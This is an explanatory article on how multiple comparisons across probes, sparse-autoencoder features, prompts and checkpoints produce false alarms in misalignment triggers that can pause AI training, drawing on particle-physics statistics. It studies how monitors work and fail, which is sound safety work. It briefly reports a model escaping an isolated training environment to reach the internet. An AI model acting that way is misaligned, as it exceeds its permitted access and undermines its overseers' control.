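# Multiple comparisons when many probes, features, prompts and checkpoints can trigger a misalignment commitment

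## What a misalignment trigger is and why many tests set it off by chance

A misalignment trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that commits an AI developer to a particular action if tests suggest that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The action might be an investigation, a pause in training or a decision not to release the model. Researchers can gather some of the evidence from inside a language model by recording the numbers it computes as it works and running statistical detectors on them.

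Detectors of this kind take little compute, so a developer can run thousands of them, on many inputs and at many stages of training. This creates the multiple comparisons problem, in which a test that rarely gives a false alarm gives many when run often enough. If any single alarm can set off the trigger, it will then go off even for a model that isn't misaligned. The developer will either stop work unnecessarily or, after this has happened a few times, stop taking the trigger seriously, which is probably worse.

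### From capability to misalignment

The first promises with this structure were about capabilities. They usually take the form described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays development or deployment until they are. Carnegie's example of such a "tripwire capability" is being able to coach a malicious actor through producing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy a model with this capability only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of it. Because tests only approximate the model's real ability, a developer can also leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the tripwire is near. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks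 of roughly this type by 2024.

Capability tests can also give wrong results. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly, or pass because it memorised similar tasks. Luck is a smaller worry, since a model is unlikely to guide a novice through the hard steps of weapon-making by accident.

A commitment about misalignment replaces "has capability X" with something like "shows signs of deception". *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise someone might have drafted in 2020, to pause if AI exhibits "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It argues that models have since met or nearly met the conditions on its list, so AI companies should pause now. The words "what looks like" specify no test or score, and they don't limit how many places the tester may look. Given enough transcripts or detectors, something will look like deception.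 A buffer makes false alarms harder to avoid, because acting early on misalignment means acting on weak signs, which chance produces most often.

### Probes, features and checkpoints

The internal numbers are the model's activations, the lists of values that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two kinds of detector matter here.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, to detect one property from a model's activations. Someone has to choose the property for each probe, so a developer tends to have tens of them rather than thousands.

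Features arrive in bulk and without labels. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. In the formulation that Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, sets out, an encoder *f* turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector and a decoder *g* turns it back, and training minimises

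‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖² + λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in the long vector, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each entry is one feature, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a grammatical structure or a topic.

Enkhbayar worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters, and the autoencoder for just one of its layers had 32,768 features. Anyone looking for "the deception feature" in that layer has that many candidates, and with thousands of candidates, chance alone will produce many apparent correlations with any target. Enkhbayar complains that interpretability researchers mostly handle this problem informally, by picking out features that look meaningful, setting arbitrary thresholds on activation strength, or reporting correlations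 without correcting for how many they checked.

Developers also save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and can run every detector again on each one.

### Flags in real training runs

Developers already consult signals like these during training. In a post on how it measures alignment, online by December 2026, OpenAI says that it tracks misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning (training in which the model gets rewards for good outcomes). It uses the flags in investigations and in "decisions about whether to continue, modify, or pause a run". The flags are one input to a judgement, and OpenAI gives neither the number of flags at which a run must stop nor their false-alarm rate, so outsiders have no numerical trigger to check.

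OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an alert procedure that comes closer to a trigger. In the first stage of monitoring, activation classifiers run at every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity on to more expensive automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. OpenAI has not published the scores that lead to a page.

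A first-stage classifier that wrongly fires on one token in a million would fire about a thousand times in every billion tokens. The later stages exist partly to handle these false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI's activation probes aim to catch as many risks as possible and accept some false alarms. By late October, frontier reinforcement learning runs skipped the probes and went straight to an AI reviewer that examines the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically during the investigation.

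Frontier runs do not stop today because an activation probe crossed a threshold, but the components of such a trigger are already in use. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use activation probes, though against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safeguards) rather than misalignment. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that OpenAI agreed with outside assessors in November 2026. Under those terms, the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse model internals to help monitor training runs, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for mandatory structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning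 run continues. Each additional requirement of this kind adds a point at which a chance result could affect whether a run continues.

Although running many tests can raise flags by chance, a flag can still point to a real problem. NDTV Profit reports that during a live training run in September 2026, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI later paused frontier reinforcement learning. Large numbers of chance alarms are dangerous largely because they could cause reviewers to miss a real one like this. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which covers its deployed products, treats a flag as a reason to review what the agent did and warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity.

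### One detector, one checkpoint

A hypothetical developer has 20 probes, one sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, 500 audit prompts and 40 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the developer runs all 500 prompts through the model, averages each detector's (a probe or feature) output over them, and compares the average with a reference, which is a model, data set or randomised network that shows what scores occur when the signal is absent. Dividing the difference by its standard error (the typical size of its random fluctuation) gives a z-score. Each detector gets one z-score per checkpoint, which makes 32,788 z-scores per checkpoint and 1,311,520 over the run.

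Averaging a detector's output over 500 prompts adds precision without adding tests. If the prompts are independent and the developer knows the reference average exactly, a shift of only 0.18 standard deviations in the output on single prompts gives a z-score of about 4, since 0.18 × √500 ≈ 4.

The null hypothesis for one of these scores is that the signal is absent, meaning the detector's average at this checkpoint is no higher than in the reference. If the two averages are equal and the developer has calibrated the detector properly, the z-score behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a score at least as high as the one observed. A z-score of 3.09 has a p-value of 0.001.

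Suppose a developer flags every detector with a p-value below 0.001, which in a one-sided test means a shift of more than 3.09 standard errors. A false positive is a flag on a detector whose null hypothesis holds, and each such detector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one at each checkpoint. Power is the probability that the test flags a real signal. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more real signals. A feature whose true shift is 4 standard errors will exceed the 3.09 threshold about 82% of the time, but would exceed a threshold of 5 only about 16% of the time.

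A false trigger is one that is met when the misalignment it stands for is absent. A statistical false positive can cause this, but so can a real change in the model. For example, a feature might shift because the model has become better at writing fiction about liars. The null hypothesis is then false and the flag is statistically correct, but the model may not be misaligned. Corrections for multiple comparisons address only the false triggers that arise by chance.

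### Many detectors, many checkpoints

Let *a* be the false-positive probability of each test and *m* the number of tests, with every null hypothesis true. One test stays quiet with probability 1 − *a*. If the tests are independent, all of them stay quiet with probability (1 − *a*)^*m*, so the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*

At the conventional level of *a* = 0.05, the formula puts the chance of at least one false alarm from the 20 probes at a single checkpoint at 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At *a* = 0.001 the chance falls to 2%, but it rises to 55% if the developer repeats the tests at 40 checkpoints, for 800 tests in total. For the 32,768 features at one checkpoint, also at *a* = 0.001, the chance of no false alarm is less than one in a hundred trillion.

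The tests are probably not independent, because features in one layer often rise and fall together and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Whether or not events are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So the chance of at least one false positive is at most *m* × *a*. This bound is 2% for the 20 probes at one checkpoint and 80% for all 800 probe tests.

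For the features, *m* × *a* is 32.8, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability because no probability exceeds 1. But *m* × *a* is also the average number of false positives, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. With a cutoff of 0.001, the developer should expect about 33 false positives among the features at every checkpoint, and about 1,311 over the 40 checkpoints, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

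Dependence changes how the flags cluster. Independent features would give about 22 to 44 flags at most checkpoints. Strongly correlated features could give long quiet stretches and then several hundred flags at once, which would look very much like a real event. If a feature's score barely changes from one checkpoint to the next, a chance flag will keep recurring, and a reviewer may mistake its persistence for confirmation.

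Most flags at p below 0.001 can still be false. Suppose exactly one of the 32,768 features carries a true signal of 4 standard errors. A checkpoint then yields an average of 0.82 true flags and about 33 false ones, so the chance that a given flag is real is roughly 1 in 40, not 99.9%.

Looking only at the most extreme scores helps less than one would hope, because the extremes grow with the size of the search. The largest of 32,768 independent standard normal scores averages about 4.13. A "four sigma" feature would look damning if it were presented alone with a label such as "concealing intentions", since its p-value as a single test is about 1 in 32,000. But it is slightly below average for the top result of a search through 32,768 features.

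| Flag every score above | Chance flags expected per checkpoint | Chance flags expected over 40 checkpoints | Probability of catching a true shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 33 | 1,311 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 41 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.38 | 16% |

The counts are for features only and assume correct calibration. If the features are independent, the bar of 4 gives a 65% chance of at least one false flag at any given checkpoint. Even the bar of 5, which most people would consider overwhelming evidence, leaves an appreciable chance of a false flag somewhere in the run. It also misses five out of six real signals of this size.

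The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag, and statisticians have two main error rates for choosing it. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, which is the full set of tests under consideration. It suits a developer who stops a run on any single flag and wants to know how likely a needless stop is. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among all flagged results, so a team investigating a list of flagged features can use it to estimate how much of the list is likely to waste their time.

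## Listing every test that can set off the trigger

Both error rates apply to a family of tests, so neither means much until the developer has listed the tests in it. A test belongs on the list if a high score on it would set off the trigger, however unlikely that score seems beforehand.

Particle physicists face the same question when they count the places where they have looked for a new particle. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, discuss the search for the Higgs boson. Earlier experiments had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV (gigaelectronvolts) with 95% confidence, so physicists could have left that range out of the count. Grosso and colleagues would include it, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. By the same reasoning, a developer should keep counting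 the features that raised no alarm in the last training run if an alarm from one of them would still stop the current run.

### Counting the tests

If each detector gets one averaged score per checkpoint, the hypothetical developer runs 800 probe tests and 1,310,720 feature tests over the run. If the trigger instead goes off whenever any feature is abnormally high on any single prompt, each prompt is a separate test for each feature at each checkpoint, which makes 655,360,000 feature tests. A threshold of 5 standard deviations would give about 188 flags by chance. This estimate assumes bell-shaped scores, which is optimistic for features that are zero on most inputs.

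Testing prompts separately can still be worthwhile, because averaging can hide rare behaviour. A feature that is 10 standard deviations above normal on one prompt and normal on the other 499 raises the z-score of the average by only 10/√500, or about 0.45. A developer worried about a model that misbehaves on very few inputs may need the larger family of tests.

The other measurement choices follow the same pattern. A choice adds no tests if the developer fixes it beforehand or averages over all its options. If the trigger responds to whichever option gives the highest score, the choice multiplies the number of tests by the number of options.

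| What can vary | The developer's plan | Factor in the count | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 20 probes, 32,768 features | 32,788 | A second autoencoder |
| Checkpoints | Any of 40 can set off the trigger | 40 | Saving the model more often |
| Prompts | Average over 500 | 1 | Flagging any single prompt (500) |
| Layers | One, fixed beforehand | 1 | Taking the highest of 8 layers (8) |
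| Token positions and pooling | Average over all tokens in a response | 1 | Also trying the final token alone (2) |
| Random seeds | One response per prompt | 1 | Flagging any of 10 attempts (10) |
| Thresholds | One, fixed beforehand | 1 | Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores |
| Judge models | Can only cancel a flag | 1 | Letting a judge raise flags by itself |

Pooling means turning the scores at many tokens into a single number. The seed is the number that starts the random process a model uses to pick its words, so a different seed gives a different response to the same prompt. The factors multiply, so 8 layers, 2 pooling rules and 10 attempts would turn the developer's 1,311,520 tests into about 210 million, even without counting each prompt separately.

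Using several thresholds on one score gives the same overall false-alarm rate as using only the lowest. With thresholds of 4 and 5, for example, any score above 5 is already above 4. The developer can investigate at 4 and pause at 5, and each action then has its own false-alarm rate. But if the developer lowers the threshold after seeing a score of 3.8, the false-alarm rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how far they would have lowered it for a smaller score.

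A judge model is a language model that reads transcripts and rates them for signs of misalignment. If it can only cancel flags from the detectors, it can't increase the number of false triggers, though it may cancel a true one. If its ratings can set off the trigger directly, it is another detector. One judge adds 40 tests, far fewer than the features add, but trying five judges, each with three sets of instructions, adds 600 in total.

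### What counts as one false alarm

The list shows how many chances there are for a false alarm. The developer also needs to choose an alarm unit, such as a task, within which repeated false alarms count as one. Ten false alarms on the same task may need only one review, while ten on different tasks need ten.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines this problem for monitors that read the activations of AI agents. Researchers usually report a monitor's false alarm rate per row of a data set, where a row might be one request to the model. Operators need to know the rate per task, and one task can contain many rows. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of rows in a task, just as it grows with the number of tests in a set. If the rows are independent and the false alarm rate is 5% per row, a harmless task has a 22.6% chance of setting off at least one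 false alarm with 5 rows, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20.

Without independence, the rate for a task with *n* rows is only known to lie between the rate per row, *p*, and the smaller of 1 and *np*. It can't be below *p*, because the task has an alarm whenever its first row does, and *np* is an upper limit for any set of tests. Gao shows that both limits are attainable. If *p* is 5%, ten rows give a rate of 5% when they always fire together and 50% when no two ever do. So even an operator who knows the rate per row exactly can't tell from it how often a task will raise a false alarm, and collecting more rows won't help.

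The choice of unit also affects how many real problems a monitor catches. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads, and let the agent attempt each case ten times. Gao then regrouped the scores into different units and reset the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm budget. A monitor that used only visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each attempt was a unit, but 2 of 38 when all ten attempts formed one unit. The counts are small and the regrouping changed which cases were available, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some drop is unsurprising because a larger unit gives more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold usually has to rise.

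For the hypothetical developer, the trigger pauses a training run, so it is natural to measure the false-trigger rate per run. If the developer allows a 5% chance of a false trigger at every checkpoint, the chance of at least one over 40 checkpoints is between 5% and 100%, depending on how the checkpoints' results are related. If they are independent, it is 87%.

### The bump at 750 GeV

Searching in many places raises the chance of a false positive, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. They report two p-values for an interesting result. The local p-value is the probability of a chance fluctuation at least that large at the place where it appeared, and the global p-value is the probability of one at least that significant anywhere in the search. Physicists usually express both as a number of standard deviations, or "sigma", much like a z-score.

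In a well-known case, the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, searched their 2015 data for new particles that decay into two photons. Such a particle would produce a bump in a graph of the photon pairs' combined mass. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported a bump near 750 GeV with a local significance of 3.9 sigma. Chance alone would produce a bump that large at a given place about once in 21,000 tries.

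But the ATLAS team had searched all masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and bump widths from zero to 10% of the mass. The width mattered a lot, because for a narrow particle the largest local significance near 750 GeV was only 2.9 sigma. To allow for the whole search, the team simulated many data sets with no new particle, found the most significant bump in each at any mass and width, and compared those bumps with the real one. The global significance was 2.1 sigma, a p-value of about 1 in 56. The ratio of the global to the local p-value, which physicists call the trial factor, was roughly 370.

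CMS saw a bump in the same place, with a local significance of about 3.4 sigma and a global significance of about 1.6 sigma, as reported in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). The agreement between two detectors was a fair reason for interest, but some theorists went much further. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) argued from the preliminary figures that the combined global significance exceeded 3 sigma and amounted to "strong evidence for new physics".

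The bump near 750 GeV did not reappear in the 2016 data. Lenzi (2016), in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, reported no significant excess there in a sample nearly four times the size of the 2015 one. With both years combined, the largest excess between 700 and 800 GeV had a global significance below 1 sigma. The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, also found nothing near 750 GeV. Its largest excess was at about 620 GeV, with a local significance of 2.4 to 2.7 sigma, depending on the type of particle, and a global significance below 1 sigma. The ATLAS Collaboration (2017), in *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states*, had more than eleven times the original data and still saw no significant deviation.

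Someone who looked only at the local figure would have put the odds against chance at 21,000 to 1. The global figure was a much better guide, and a result with a probability of 1 in 56 is unremarkable when a laboratory runs hundreds of searches.

### Why the effective number of tests is smaller than the count

ATLAS used simulations because the number of masses it tested would have been a poor estimate of the trial factor. Tests at two very close masses use mostly the same photon pairs, so running both is hardly different from running one. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would give the same chance of at least one false positive as the tests actually run.

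Suppose that the 32,768 features come in groups of eight perfect copies. The effective number is then 4,096. With a threshold of 4 standard errors, the chance of a false flag somewhere at a checkpoint falls from 65% to 12%. The average number of false flags is still 1.04, because when one does occur it brings seven copies with it. Real features are only partly correlated, so their effective number is somewhere between these extremes. (Negative correlation can push it slightly above the count, as with Gao's rows that never fire together.)

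Physicists can estimate their trial factor cheaply because mass is a continuous scale. As they move along it, the evidence for a particle rises and falls in a smooth curve. Under a method due to Gross and Vitells, they simulate about 100 data sets with no signal, count how often the curve climbs past a low level, and use a known formula to extrapolate to high ones. In an example that Grosso and colleagues describe, this gives *N* = 5.58 effectively independent search regions. For a local significance of *Z* sigma the trial factor is then approximately

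1 + *N* × √(π/2) × *Z*

which is about 22 at 3 sigma and 36 at 5 sigma. So a trial factor worked out for a weak result is too small for a strong one. Something similar happens with correlated features. Two features with a moderate correlation will often exceed a threshold of 2 together, but will rarely exceed 5 together, so at high thresholds they behave more like separate tests.

Experts can disagree considerably about the correction, even for a simple scan. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) re-examines claimed signs of a new particle with a mass of about 151 GeV. The original researchers multiplied their local p-value by 5. Dividing the mass range by the detector's resolution, a common rule of thumb, gives a factor of about 14, and simulations together with the Gross–Vitells method gave about 12.

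Features are harder because they have no natural order, as masses do. The developer could estimate the effective number from the correlations between features, but 32,768 features have about 537 million pairs. A correlation table estimated from 500 prompts can contain at most 499 independent patterns of variation, however many really exist, so it could make the features look far more redundant than they are. If the developer underestimates the effective number, it will set the threshold too low and get more false triggers than it promised. Using the full count is safer but makes real signals easier to miss. The developer could instead rerun the whole search many times on data without the signal, as ATLAS did, but this requires a trustworthy source of such data.

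### Tests that nobody ran

Some tests that belong in the family never appear in any log. ATLAS reprocessed its 2015 collisions with improved photon software, and Lenzi reports that the bump's local significance fell from 3.9 to 3.4 sigma, a result about seven times more likely to arise by chance. ATLAS had good reasons for the change. But if an analyst chooses between two reasonable ways of processing the data after seeing the results, the reported p-value is no longer accurate.

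Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiple comparisons can be a problem without any dishonesty. If an analyst fixes all the choices φ about how to run a test *T* before seeing the data *y*, and then computes *T*(*y*; φ), the p-value is valid. An analyst who tries many values of φ and reports the best result is fishing. Gelman and Loken think that researchers mostly run a single test *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the choices depend on the data. These researchers sincerely believe there is nothing to correct because they ran only one analysis, but they would have run a different one if the data had been different.

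One of their examples is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers measured arm circumference and reported a difference between richer and poorer men. In the American sample, this difference wasn't significant on the scale used in Denmark, but it became significant after the researchers removed two survey questions they considered unreliable in the United States. Removing the questions may well have been sensible, but they decided to do it after seeing the data.

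An audit of a language model involves similar choices. Suppose a deception probe scores high at checkpoint 23 on the final token of each response, but not on the average over all tokens. The analyst reports the final-token score, reasoning that the model has settled on its answer by then. If only the average had been high, the analyst could just as reasonably have reported that because it is less noisy. With 8 layers, 2 pooling rules and 3 defensible ways of excluding bad prompts, the reported test could have taken 48 forms. If each form has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the analyst would always have reported one that flagged, the real rate could be as high as 4.8%. A developer who wants to continue training could use the same freedom to choose a version that stays below the threshold.

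A complete log of the tests the developer ran is necessary but not sufficient, because a p-value's validity also depends on what the developer would have done with different data. Gelman (2016) makes this point in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, about the American Statistical Association's advice that researchers disclose how many analyses they conducted and which ones.

Hypothetical tests count because a p-value depends on data that might have occurred. Gelman and Loken admit that this reasoning is "somewhat paradoxical". It can also seem unfair to penalise an analyst for tests nobody ran, and there is no obvious limit to how many one could imagine. Gelman and Loken also accept that multiple comparisons matter much less when real differences are large and measurements precise. A feature that shifts by 20 standard errors under every reasonable analysis hardly needs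 the correction. For weaker signals, the developer can eliminate the hypothetical tests by making the analysis choices before testing. For AgentDojo, for example, Gao fixed the layer, the pooling rule, the random seeds and the method for setting thresholds in advance.

### One checkpoint, one run or one year

Even with a complete list of tests, a developer must still decide how much of its activity belongs in one family. Grosso and colleagues describe the same problem in a physics laboratory. A graduate student might count the places searched in one analysis, the head of a research programme all its analyses, and the director every analysis at every experiment. A 3 sigma bump that excites the student may be unremarkable to someone responsible for hundreds of searches.

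In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. He concluded that physicists should expect several 4 sigma flukes annually, and that a bump below about 5 sigma was only a reason to repeat the experiment. Nobody calculates a correction for individual results that covers every potential bump in the field. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) calls the truly global significance of a local excess "hard or impossible to estimate". Physicists rely on the customary 5 sigma threshold to leave enough margin.

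An AI developer has a more manageable choice of which tests to group into a family. Suppose it does six training runs a year, each with 40 checkpoints, and limits the chance of a false trigger to 5% across whichever family it picks.

| Family | Tests | Promise it supports | Chance of a false trigger during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 32,788 | "At any given checkpoint, the chance of a false trigger is at most 5%." | Nearly 100% |
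| One training run | 1,311,520 | "In any given run, the chance of a false trigger is at most 5%." | 26% |
| All runs in a year | 7,869,120 | "In any given year, the chance of a false trigger is at most 5%." | 5% |

The last column assumes that the developer uses the whole 5% and that checkpoints and runs are independent. Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints would lower the first figure, but probably not enough to make the promise reassuring.

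A checkpoint family is reasonable if the trigger only starts a review. The developer should expect up to two false reviews per run, which its staff could handle. It would be a poor choice if the developer has promised to pause when the trigger is set off, because most runs would stop at least once on a false alarm.

A year-long family gives outsiders the clearest promise, since a regulator or the public will judge the company on its whole record. However, the developer has to guess in January how many runs it will carry out by December. The larger family also requires stronger evidence from every detector, so the developer will miss more real signals. A company that wanted a weaker trigger could get one by adding irrelevant tests to the family.

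For a trigger that pauses a run, the best family is probably the training run, because that is what a false alarm interrupts. The developer should state which family it picked when it publishes the error rate. Grosso and colleagues consider a global p-value incomplete without a statement of where the analyst searched, and Gao warns that a guarantee for one new task doesn't extend to several groups of tasks at once or to a series of redeployments. A developer that promises a 5% false-alarm rate per run and does six runs a year should also tell people to expect up to one false pause about every three years.

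## Finding out what scores an unproblematic model would give

Once the developer has listed the tests, each one needs a valid p-value. This means that when the null hypothesis holds, a p-value of 0.001 or lower comes up at most once in a thousand tests on average. All corrections for multiple comparisons assume this, so they can't repair invalid p-values.

The counts so far hold only if a feature with nothing to detect produces z-scores with a standard deviation of exactly 1. If the developer has underestimated the random fluctuation and the true standard deviation is 1.2, a score of 5 is only 4.17 true standard deviations above the mean. At a threshold of 5, the 32,768 features will then produce about 20 false flags over 40 checkpoints instead of 0.38. At a threshold of 2, the same mistake would only about double the false flags. Small errors in the reference distribution matter most at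 high thresholds, which are needed to limit false flags when searching thousands of features.

### Five references

The ideal reference would be a model known to be aligned. Nobody has one, so the developer has to choose a substitute, and each substitute tests a different null hypothesis.

| Reference | Null hypothesis | How a harmless model could still be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts, same model | The detector's average is no higher on audit prompts than on ordinary ones | The audit prompts mention lying more often |
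| Same scores, shuffled labels | The scores have nothing to do with the labels | The two groups of prompts differ in length or style |
| Same architecture, random weights | The result needs nothing that the model learned in training | The model has learned something harmless |
| Earlier checkpoint | The detector's average has not risen since then | The model has improved at an ordinary skill |
| Separately trained models believed sound | This model is one more product of the process that made the sound ones | The developer has changed the training data |

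Developers usually combine benign prompts with label shuffling. For example, a developer runs 500 audit prompts and 500 benign ones, and takes the difference between a feature's average scores on the two sets. To find out how large a difference chance would produce, they shuffle the labels "audit" and "benign" among the 1,000 stored scores and recompute the difference many times. This is a permutation test. It doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, so it suits features that are zero on most inputs. But it requires the labels to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, so any systematic difference between the two groups of prompts will count as a signal.

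Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint controls for the prompts, because both get the same ones. The comparison can't reveal a problem the model already had at that checkpoint, and it becomes harder to interpret as further training makes the model less like that checkpoint.

The trigger is meant to detect whether a model differs from ones that turned out fine, and comparing it with separately trained models comes closest to testing this. But the developer only believes those models are sound, and may be wrong. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among them and one is secretly misaligned, that score may well come from the misaligned model, making the threshold too high.

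### The salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

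*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised), a position paper, describes the same kind of failure in language models. The authors replaced all the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. In each layer, they found the main directions along which the activations varied and tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the random network had learned nothing about film reviews.

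The authors deliberately applied no correction, and they expect a standard one would remove these correlations. Results that are large compared with chance but ordinary for a random network are harder to deal with. In a second experiment, the authors trained probes to read sentiment from the real BERT on 1,000 sentences, and did the same with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. The probe on the real model did far better than guessing at every layer, so no correction for the number of layers would have removed the result. Yet the test could not distinguish the real model from the random copies at any layer.

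A probe can succeed on a random network because even random weights give each word its own pattern of activations. The average over a sentence therefore carries information about which words are in it, and words such as "awful" are good clues to a review's sentiment. A deception probe could likewise succeed by detecting words that happen to be common in the dishonest examples.

Failing this comparison doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. In a test for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, but the paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about grammar. Much of that information is already present in the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and remains after passing through random layers. A third experiment tested for the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160M, a small language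 model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones.

Random weights are therefore useful for disqualifying a detector but not for setting a trigger's threshold, because a random network produces gibberish and has no aims. A model that scores higher than a random network has learned something relevant to the detector, but a perfectly aligned model would score higher too.

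### Features from networks that learned nothing

A further problem with features is that their labels can look convincing even when the network is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they drew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another, they also kept the original embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step.

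A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature from the texts that activated it. To score the description, the researchers had a language model use it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new examples. Trained and randomised models often had similar scores, particularly the larger models. The scoring method still had some value, because scores fell to nearly chance in a control that replaced a token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

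The features did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. In randomised models, they tended to respond to one token or a handful, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent something more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

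In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only slightly from a random start, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge through the autoencoder's features.

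A label such as "concealing intentions" on one of the hypothetical developer's flagged features adds little to the evidence, because an automated procedure can produce a plausible label even for a feature of a random network. The developer could also miss real deception. In an artificial data set with 3,200 known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that when some features were much rarer than others, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. If deception is rare in the training text, the developer's 32,768 features may not include it, and then the trigger will not go off whatever reference the developer chooses.

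### How small a p-value can shuffling give?

Suppose the developer shuffles the labels *B* times and finds that *b* of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one. The obvious p-value is *b*/*B*, but this is slightly too low. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that the correct formula is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

If the labels mean nothing, the real difference is one of *B* + 1 equally plausible differences, so it has a 1 in *B* + 1 chance of being the largest. When it is the largest, the obvious formula gives a p-value of zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect. Those 30 survive every correction, because zero multiplied by any number of tests is still zero. The developer's 32,768 features would produce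 about 33 zeros at each checkpoint.

The correct formula avoids the zeros but can't go below 1/(*B* + 1). With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and a search through 32,768 features needs much smaller ones. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance of a false flag at a checkpoint and divides it equally among the features, each feature has to reach

0.05 / 32,768 ≈ 0.0000015

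For 1/(*B* + 1) to be that small, *B* must be at least 655,359. Even then, a feature passes only if its real difference is larger than the difference in every shuffle. If the 5% has to cover all 1,311,520 tests in the run, the minimum rises to 26,230,399 shuffles.

Shuffling the prompts this many times takes little computation because the developer runs the 1,000 prompts once and stores the scores. Each shuffle only adds up about 33 million stored numbers in a new arrangement. All 655,359 shuffles come to about 21 trillion additions, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. One method of controlling the family-wise error rate keeps only the highest score from each shuffle and needs far fewer shuffles.

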